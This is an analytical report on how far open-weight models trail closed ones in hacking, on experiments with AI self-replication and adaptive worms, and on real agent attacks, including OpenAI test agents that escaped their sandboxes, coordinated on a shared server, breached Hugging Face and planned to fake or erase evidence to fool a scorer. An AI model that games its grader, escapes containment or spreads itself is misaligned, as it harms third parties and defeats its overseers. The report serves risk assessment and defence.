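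OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. It assumed that people would remove the safeguards, and tried to find out how dangerous the result could be. It trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Both did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

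The *Singapore Consensus* recommends this kind of test. But testers have limited time to find the best alteration, while outsiders can keep trying for years. The comparison with o3 is also useful only as long as o3 itself is harmless.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a set of tests as a given open-weight model. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January.

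Individual cases vary a good deal from the average. Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The 8 points are also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch's error margins are several points wide too, so the four-month figure is rough.

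In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured hacking ability alone. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

The gap was wider on longer attacks. AISI also runs "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole break-in by itself. GLM-5.2 got about as far on these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, but the ranges are closer to what a persistent agent would have to do. In 2025, AISI found open-weight models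 6 to 10 months behind.

| Measured by | Published | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated break-ins | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks, combined | 6 to 7 months |

The last row, on GLM-5.3, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's finding that the gap was narrowing, since the two use different tests and closed models had improved sharply in the spring.

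An attacker can also make up for part of the lag by spending more on running a model. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. The Decoder reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models are also about 5.7 months behind, so they can handle tasks roughly half as long. When Lyptus let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, its limit rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the measured rate. This result is for one closed model and can't establish that open-weight models gain as much from more tokens. If they do, a patient attacker could use an old model for tasks that defenders expect only a newer one to complete.

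The price of running a model is unlikely to stop an attacker. AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its cyber ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Working out a date

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need around 20 hours. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one should have completed it between August and November 2026.

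It happened sooner. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, at first only as an online service, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI tested K3 with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. If Moonshot kept to its date, the weights were public less than four months after AISI's report on Mythos Preview.

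But K3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview overall. It reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. The two most reliable US models finished in six and seven of their ten attempts. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

How reassuring that is depends on whether the attacker can tolerate failed attempts. If K3 succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, and at GLM-5.2's price they would cost about $1,000. A criminal who doesn't care which company he breaks into can try 22 companies. His odds look worse against one particular company, because failed attempts may set off alarms, which AISI's range doesn't have.

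K3 was clearly behind the leading US models on a harder test, ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. The test consists of 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each. The last stage is to run any program the attacker chooses on the victim's computer. The US models, tested with their safeguards off, reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws, and K3 did not reach it on any.

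Part of the explanation is Mythos Preview itself, which Epoch AI found to be around seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. AISI warned that the lag it measured cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat this jump. If they stay on the old trend, the lag grows by seven months, and an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 fits this slower schedule. It was announced in August, so Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

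The date depends on what the model has to be able to do. If one lucky break-in is enough, the date was July 2026, but an open-weight model that writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview may not appear until 2027. Many attacks don't need that level of skill. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

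### When the estimate fails

What matters to a defender is lead time:

lead time = date the attacker first has the capability − date the defender first has it.

The lag between closed and open-weight models only partly determines how much lead time defenders get. Suppose a closed model can find flaws in hospital software, and an equally strong open-weight model follows six months later. If hospitals' security teams get the closed model after two months, they have a four-month lead over criminals who wait for the open-weight one. But if a foreign intelligence service steals the closed model's weights after three months, the hospitals' lead over that service is only one month. If a state trained its own equally strong model a month before the closed one was finished, the hospitals are three months behind that state.

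The last case is the hardest to estimate, because published lags cover only models that outsiders can test. A state has no reason to publish the weights of a model it built for espionage, or to submit it to AISI. Defenders would have to infer its strength from chip purchases, the work of the engineers involved, or attacks. That evidence is uncertain too. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips despite US export controls. If so, a forecast based on the chips a country can legally buy would have been too optimistic.

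Delaying a release makes the date later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lag. The delay helps only until someone else publishes an equally strong model, so if a rival had done so after ten days, the last four days would have gained defenders nothing. Proposals to restrict open weights aim for longer delays that apply to every developer.

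An estimate can also be too late if it counts from the announcement of a capability rather than the model's release. AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, a range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Adding 4 to 7 months to that date gives April to July 2027 for an open-weight model that can do the same. But AFP reported that OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and counting from then gives January to April 2027. The earlier window is safer to plan for, because having no lead time is worse than wasting some money by preparing too early.

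Even then, defenders could use the date only to predict when an open-weight model will pass this particular test. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. Help Net Security adds that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

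## Establishing what a persistent agent can do: the experiments

Breaking into a company network, as the two OpenAI models did in Zero Energy, is only part of what an agent must do to keep running without an operator. It also needs a machine to run on, the money to pay for one or the skill to steal one, and a way to start again after somebody switches it off. Since 2024, researchers have tested many of these abilities one at a time and some together. The best agents now succeed about four times out of five on some tests. But in every experiment the researchers made part of the work much easier than it would be outside a laboratory, so the set-up matters at least as much as the success rate.

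### What survival requires

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published in 2025, divides autonomous replication into four parts. The agent has to obtain resources, get hold of a model's weights, start the model on another machine and stay there for a long time.

The student's forgotten website-repair agent already pays its own server bill and has its weights on the server. To copy itself, it would have to rent a second server, install the right software, copy the weights to it, start the model and check that the copy works. To keep running, both copies would have to survive restarts, expired payment cards and eventually somebody trying to remove them.

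An agent that rents its own hardware will find it harder to pay for a stronger model, which needs more chips. GLM-5.3 needs about five data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip per hour, each copy costs $240 a day to run. A model with 27 billion weights fits on one such chip and costs $48 a day. An agent that hijacks machines pays nothing, but it has to find ones that are both poorly protected and powerful enough, and their owners may notice.

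For an agent that runs on a closed model, the second part is the hardest. It would have to copy hundreds of gigabytes of weights out of the developer's data centre, past security meant to stop spies. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can instead copy the weights from the machine it is already using, or download them again from a public site.

A third kind of agent is a small program that holds no weights itself, but sends each question to a commercial model over the internet and carries out the answer. The program is easy to copy and runs on almost any device, but every decision it makes passes through the provider's computers. The provider can read the requests and close the account, which immediately stops every copy using it. To continue, the agent would need another account and usually another means of payment. An agent that runs on open weights has no such account to close,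 so defenders have to deal with the machines it runs on.

### The first tests, in 2024 and 2025

RepliBench contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. Black and colleagues tested five leading models on it and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. The models could, for example, rent cloud servers and copy weights out of a weakly secured system, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups.

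An agent can do well on the component tasks and still fail at the whole job, because errors compound. If replication takes ten steps and the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it completes all ten only 35% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes them 82% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. This calculation ignores the fact that real agents can notice a mistake and try again, but it helps explain why results on complete replication have risen so suddenly.

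Before RepliBench came out, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI models had completed the whole process of self-replication. They gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, tools for operating a computer and told them to copy themselves. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten. In one scenario, the researchers set up the model to copy itself when it detected that it was about to be shut down. In another, they told it to make a copy that would make further copies. A larger study from the same university in March 2025 reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves, including one with only 14 billion weights.

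Critics dispute the first Fudan paper's description of this as crossing a "red line". The models mostly copied files, started programs and fixed errors, which any competent coding agent can do. Nobody was guarding the computer, and the weights were already on it. Each model also had only ten trials, and five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as replication. *SOCK* (2025), another set of tests, grades replication by level, because copying a file on one computer is much easier and less dangerous than setting up a copy on a neighbouring computer. Eight models attempted its tasks, and 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task succeeded. No model got beyond the second level for either replication or persistence.

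BGR points out that the Fudan models were also following instructions. That matters a great deal if the worry is an unaligned model escaping without being told to, but much less if the worry is a criminal with a safeguard-free model, because he can tell it to replicate.

### Copying by breaking in

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added the step that the Fudan experiments lacked by requiring its agents to break into another computer, install the necessary software and start a working model there. The target computers' web applications had four well-known kinds of flaw.

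| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6% to 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

Alibaba's Qwen models have open weights. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights, so the newer Qwen did better than its predecessor with less than a quarter of the weights.

The highest score, 81% for Opus 4.6, measures only how well Opus can break into a computer and set up a model there. Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so an agent running on it had no copy of its weights to install. Whatever it started on the target computer must have used some other model's weights or called Opus over the internet.

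Qwen3.6-27B could copy itself in the full sense. The Slop, an AI news site, reports that after a single instruction the model spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Palisade stopped the experiment after three stages, with the last copy still running. One chain shows that a small open-weight model can do this, but gives little idea of how often it would succeed.

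Palisade made replication easier for the agents in several ways. The website Live in the Future notes that a competent administrator would have fixed the flaws, that Palisade explicitly told the agents to replicate, and that the agents' commands ran without anyone's approval. The target computers also had chips capable of running the model.

Outside the laboratory, an agent may spend most of its effort finding a suitable target. A replicator spreads only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs to attack just over three suitable machines to reach that threshold. If only one machine in 200 had both a flaw the agent could use and enough computing power, the copy would need to try about 600 machines, and each failed attempt would give someone another chance to notice. At Opus's 81% success rate, it would still need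 to try about 250.

### The Toronto worm

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Ordinary worms carry a fixed list of flaws to exploit, so repairing those flaws stops them. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days through a flaw whose repair had been available for months.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine. It runs on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics chip (GPU). The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. They had given these machines common flaws of the kind found in real company networks. Each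 run lasted seven days without human help.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies in a run averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven at most.

The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that percentage matches 23.1 machines divided by 31.3 flaws. Dividing by all 33 machines gives 70%. The paper's 61.8% for copying does use 33 machines, so the counts are safer to quote than the percentages. By those counts, the worm copied itself to about 88% of the machines it had taken over, so breaking in was harder than replicating.

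Only the copies on machines with a GPU could have operated independently, because the worm installed the model itself on those machines. On weaker devices, it installed only a small agent that queried a model on one of the GPU machines. If defenders had removed all the GPU machines, the remaining agents would have had no model to direct them.

The worm spread fairly slowly. Including the original agent, it grew from one copy to about 21 in a week, doubling every 1.6 days on average. At that pace, it would reach 200,000 machines in about four weeks if nobody removed any copies. The estimate is rough, since a worm on such a small network soon runs out of new targets and might spread faster on a larger one. But it suggests that defenders would have more time to respond than they had with WannaCry.

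Defenders might have less time to prepare. The worm read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed in 2026, after the model's training data ended. Many organisations take weeks to install repairs, so a worm that can use a notice within days of publication would reach them before they had done so.

Guan and colleagues also argue that earlier evaluations found small models harmless because a small model often reasons well enough to choose the next step but doesn't know the technical details needed to carry it out. Their program supplies those details when the model needs them and keeps a record of what the worm has discovered. If they are right, a developer who tests a model with only a simple program around it could seriously underestimate what an attacker can do with the same weights.

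The researchers put flaws in the machines on purpose, so the results can't be used to predict how much of a real network the worm would take over. But they also chose not to help the worm hide, and a criminal would not hold back in this way. The paper is still under peer review, and the researchers have withheld the worm's code, so nobody outside the team has yet repeated the result.

### Anthropic's television boxes

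Both Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm needed GPUs, which are scarce outside data centres, offices and gamers' homes. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether a replicator could run on cheap household devices instead. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, and published their results on 12 October. They tested different parts of the problem separately, and much of the confusion about their post comes from treating the separate results as one.

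In an experiment on computing power, the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split one of Google's Gemma models across them, so that each box did part of the calculation. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the post at length. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, so an agent that needed 100,000 to find a new device and set up a model there would take about three days. Zhou and Freeman also expect such a replicator to need days to double.

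Another experiment tested whether a small model could set up hardware it hadn't seen before. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, got a model running on eight of nine hardware types. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that when each copy left notes for the next, the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. The weights stayed the same, so all the improvement came from the notes. This could matter a great deal for a real replicator, because once one copy worked out how to use an unfamiliar device, every later copy would have the solution.

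The last experiment combined the steps. An agent had to scan a small emulated network, get onto another device, install a model, start it and move on to the next. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that could do all of this, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. But the researchers had left the devices open, so the agent hardly had to break in, and the post calls the results an "upper bound on real-world success".

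GLM-5.2 is also far too large for a television box. It ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. GLM-5.2 did the difficult work but never copied itself, and the Llama model was not shown to be capable of that work. The Fudan researchers' definition of self-replication requires that the copy be able to do what the original can, so this did not qualify. Palisade's chain of Qwen copies and the GPU machines in the Toronto experiment are better evidence of self-replication.

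A household botnet (a network of hijacked devices under common control) would have surprisingly little computing power. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a conventional botnet of more than 1.8 million Android devices. If each group of 15 devices ran one copy of a model as fast as Anthropic's boxes did, the botnet would produce about 47,000 tokens a second. An H100, a common data-centre chip, might produce 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second from a similar model when handling many requests at once, so the whole botnet would match about 25 to 50 H100s. Renting 40 of them costs around $80 an hour.

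Such a botnet would be useful to an attacker or an unaligned agent because it has no bill to pay and no single machine whose loss would stop it, though nobody would build one to save money on computing. Its 1.8 million internet connections could also flood websites with traffic, even if the model behind them is slow.

### Whether the forecast is coming true

Zhou and Freeman predict that if small models (up to 30 billion weights) keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's performance on this test by the end of 2026. They say replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". The 2026 date applies to the test result, not to a working botnet.

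No small model had met the forecast on Anthropic's own test when the post came out. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. The October coverage of the post doesn't report that any has passed since. To settle the question, Anthropic or somebody else with the same test would have to run it on the small models released before the end of the year.

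The other experiments make the forecast look plausible. Qwen3.6-27B is within the size limit, and it had already completed the full cycle for Palisade in May, with a harder break-in than Anthropic's. The Toronto worm also completed the full cycle, using a model that fits on one GPU. But these models ran on better hardware, and the Toronto team had put a lot of work into the software around theirs. Their success suggests that a small model can come close to GLM-5.2's result with the right software, perhaps without any further improvement in the model.

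Running on television boxes is harder. In Anthropic's experiments, running a 26-billion-weight model or something close to it takes a group of boxes, so a replicator would have to capture a whole group to make one more working copy. If an owner unplugged one box, the others in its group could stop working until they found a replacement. The replicator would also have to do all its planning at a fraction of a token per second.

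Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have expected serious danger around the summer of 2027, though he added that Anthropic probably has information he lacks. The two dates differ by only about half a year, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what a replicator could do once it existed.

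### What botnet researchers dispute

Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech, has studied worms since the early 2000s. Zhou and Freeman cite a study of Mirai that he co-wrote. Mirai was the botnet of cameras and routers that knocked Amazon, Reddit and other large sites offline for many users in 2016. Bailey told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to appear, but he doubts that Anthropic has shown much about what form they will take.

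His first objection is that the break-in was trivial. He is right, and Anthropic concedes this when it refers to an upper bound. The objection is weaker against Palisade and the Toronto team, whose agents had to exploit flaws, though the researchers had chosen or planted those flaws.

Bailey also says that splitting a model across devices isn't full propagation, in which a worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine. He thinks a real AI botnet would more likely put a small program on each device and have it take instructions from elsewhere in the network. The Toronto worm did roughly this on its weaker machines.

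The answer matters for defense. If thousands of small programs depend on a few machines that run the model, a defender who finds those machines could disable the rest. If each device or group of devices can run the model by itself, the defender has no such small set of machines to target. Anthropic's warning that its replicator would have no central point to shut off applies only to the second design, and the test that GLM-5.2 passed used a central server.

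Bailey's remaining objection is that adaptability isn't new. Mirai ran on many kinds of device, although its makers had to prepare a version for each kind of processor. He agrees that an AI doing this work itself would be new, but he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated it convincingly. The model's success on eight of nine hardware types is some evidence for it, but the model was setting up those devices rather than attacking them. Bailey expects AI to change the economics of building botnets without making them do anything new. That would still be a serious change if preparing an attack for an unfamiliar device took a few hours of computing instead of a week of a programmer's time.

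Engadget's article includes no reply from Anthropic to these criticisms. The post already addresses one of them by saying that the form replication will take is uncertain. It could be what the researchers call a "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a strong hacking model that spreads through data centres, or a model that tricks people into giving it computing credits. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres.

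Other specialists disagree about how worried to be. In the Otago Daily Times article *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Anthropic does have reasons to make open-weight models look dangerous, since it competes with their makers and filed to go public soon after the post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says nobody yet knows how likely such replication is. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver finds it worrying that a worm could improvise, even though the tests were run under controlled conditions.

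A more practical objection, which experts raise in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, is that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would attract attention. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, GLM-5.3's 320 gigabytes would take about seven hours. But at one byte per weight, a model with 27 billion weights would take 36 minutes, and one with 9 billion would take 12. The objection is strong against the largest models but gets weaker as small ones improve. It also applies only to monitored networks, which many companies have but hardly any households do.

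An agent can break into a machine with known flaws and start a working copy of itself there, and a small open-weight model is enough to do this. The evidence that it could survive for long is much weaker. The longest of these experiments lasted a week, and the agent never had to cover its own costs or contend with people trying to remove it. OpenAI's agents have since attacked real systems, but they did so from a laboratory's machines and at its expense.

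| What the agent must do | What experiments have shown | What researchers supplied or assumed | What none of these experiments tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain money and machines | Guan and colleagues' worm took over 23.1 of 33 machines on average | Machines with known flaws, some with GPUs | Earning enough to pay for servers month after month; finding suitable machines on the open internet |
| Get hold of weights | Qwen3.6-27B and the Toronto worm copied open weights to new machines | Weights that anyone can download | Stealing a leading closed model's weights from its developer |
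| Start a working copy | Up to seven generations in the Toronto runs; three stages across four countries in Palisade's | An instruction to replicate, and a program for carrying it out | How often a model would spread over the open internet without being told to |
| Use cheap devices | 15 television boxes ran a model at 0.39 tokens a second; GLM-5.2 reached eight emulated devices | Open access to the devices, and a separate server for GLM-5.2 | A small model doing the whole job from devices it has hijacked |
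| Stay in place | The Toronto worm operated for seven days without human help | A network with nobody working to remove it | Surviving active defence, or lasting for months |

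## Learning from attacks that agents have already carried out

In replication tests, researchers choose the targets and don't interfere with the agents, whereas the target of a real attack belongs to someone else, who may be watching. The five cases below range from a hobbyist's stunt in 2023 to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for which there is far more evidence than for the others.

| Case and operator | Model and its safeguards | Human direction | Scale | How it came to light | How it ended |
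|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT, 2023; a hobbyist | GPT-4, with its filters bypassed | Five goals, one of them to "destroy humanity" | Web searches and a few tweets | Its maker publicised it | No known harm |
| Espionage campaign, 2025; a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | Claude, with safeguards on; the operators misled it | People chose targets and approved each new stage | About 30 targets, a few of them breached | Anthropic noticed the activity on its accounts | Anthropic closed the accounts |
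| Mexican government bodies, December 2025 to January 2026; a criminal or state group, identity unknown | An AI agent; state of safeguards unclear | People, with the agent's support throughout | Six bodies breached in nine days | The group's conversations leaked | The group stole data from some of them |
| Taiwanese government systems, July 2026; unknown, China suspected | Unidentified model in free agent software; the operators misled it | People chose the targets and built the system | 21 systems mapped, 85 accounts cracked, about 2,500 personnel records taken | Government monitors saw unusual activity | The ministry says the affected bodies "handled" it |
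| Hugging Face, July 2026; OpenAI, by accident | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with several safeguards off | None beyond the original test instructions | About 700 agents | Hugging Face's automated monitoring | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI later shut the research model down |

### Attacks that people ordered

ChaosGPT had extremely hostile goals but could do almost nothing to achieve them. By 2025 agents were much more useful to an attacker. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, describes a group that built an attack system around Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The system split each break-in into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. People chose about 30 targets and approved each move to the next stage but didn't direct the individual steps. Anthropic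 estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

Claude's safeguards were on throughout. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing a client's defences, and each small job looked harmless by itself. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Claude had also hindered its operators by claiming to have found passwords that did not work. Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, because it held the records, and Anthropic also sells Claude as a tool for defence.

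The Mexican attacks seem to have been less automated. The security company Trend Micro used leaked conversations to reconstruct how a group it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040 got into six government bodies. In its account, an agent supported the work from first entry to data theft.

The Taiwanese case became public in August 2026, when the Israeli security firm Dream described an attack that had lasted about four days in July. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that experts suspect hackers from China, but that neither Dream nor Taiwan would confirm the attack's origin. Taiwan's digital ministry said only that it came from overseas. CNN credits Dream with discovering the attack, but the ministry says its own monitoring units first spotted it in July, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026).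 If the ministry is right, ordinary monitoring detected the attack, but only after the attackers had taken the personnel records.

The ministry called the attack a "hybrid approach", in which hackers combined conventional methods with agents. Several outlets called it the first fully autonomous attack on a government, but Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, said in SC World's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* that "near-autonomous" was more accurate, because people had picked the targets, set the objectives and assembled the software. What the agents exploited matters more to defenders than the label. Surace points to familiar failures in how the agencies controlled access to accounts, and Chen Burshan of Skyhawk Security notes that attackers can do serious damage without any undiscovered flaws. Better account security would probably have stopped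 much of this attack, whether people or agents were choosing each step.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block hacking requests in its products. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also lacked the products' standing instructions and the second model that reviews risky actions.

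Neither model used in the attack appears to have been a version built simply to obey, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation non-profit METR and one from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, but never meant to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers with its filters on.

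OpenAI relied on isolation in place of the missing safeguards. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet connection, but all the agents could fetch software from a shared internal server.

Tens of thousands of agents took part in the tests. On 8 July one of them began leaving messages for others on the shared server. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Some agents handed out work, and others recruited agents with little budget left to try experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that no single agent of similar ability could have reached.

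The agents got onto the public internet through previously unknown flaws in the server software. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them. The attack began the next day, a Saturday, and about 700 agents joined it. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

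The damage was small compared with that access. The company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents reached, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. The agents could have done far more harm with the same access if they had tried.

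### What the agents were after

Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI has never seen a model solve 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly and had been trained not to give up looked for another way to pass.

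OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to read their records and fail them for getting the flag improperly, so they looked for ways to fake or erase the evidence. Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find out what the scorer checked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have simply submitted the flags.

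The agents were not after money, secrets or survival. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. But the agents' reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and more than 90% of them joined in.

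OpenAI found part of the explanation in the research model's training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received full reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI's review found that both this kind of cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems became more common as training went on.

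In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the usual safeguards, which are the instructions and software from its products, made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. However, OpenAI ran these experiments after the attack and on its own models. A hundredfold reduction would also still have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents might never have organised themselves as the 700 did, although a single agent was enough to start the message board.

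### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had plenty of warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, and OpenAI's own account gives the dates:

- In May, during training, agents began leaving one another notes on the shared server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams saw both things happening at about that time.
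- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the agents' use of the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and repaired the weaknesses they knew of. The people in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board.
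- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

So the alarms worked and people looked into them, but misjudged what they meant. Each episode could be mistaken for a minor technical problem, and stopping a test has drawbacks.

Hugging Face, the victim, responded more quickly. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses AI models to sort its security alerts, and several alerts taken together revealed the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. The agents lost their access on 13 July. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

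Hugging Face was also lucky that the attacker had already lost most of its coordinators when staff were removing it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same moment, including those of every coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why.

To find out what had happened, staff had to read a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first gave it to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. They then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

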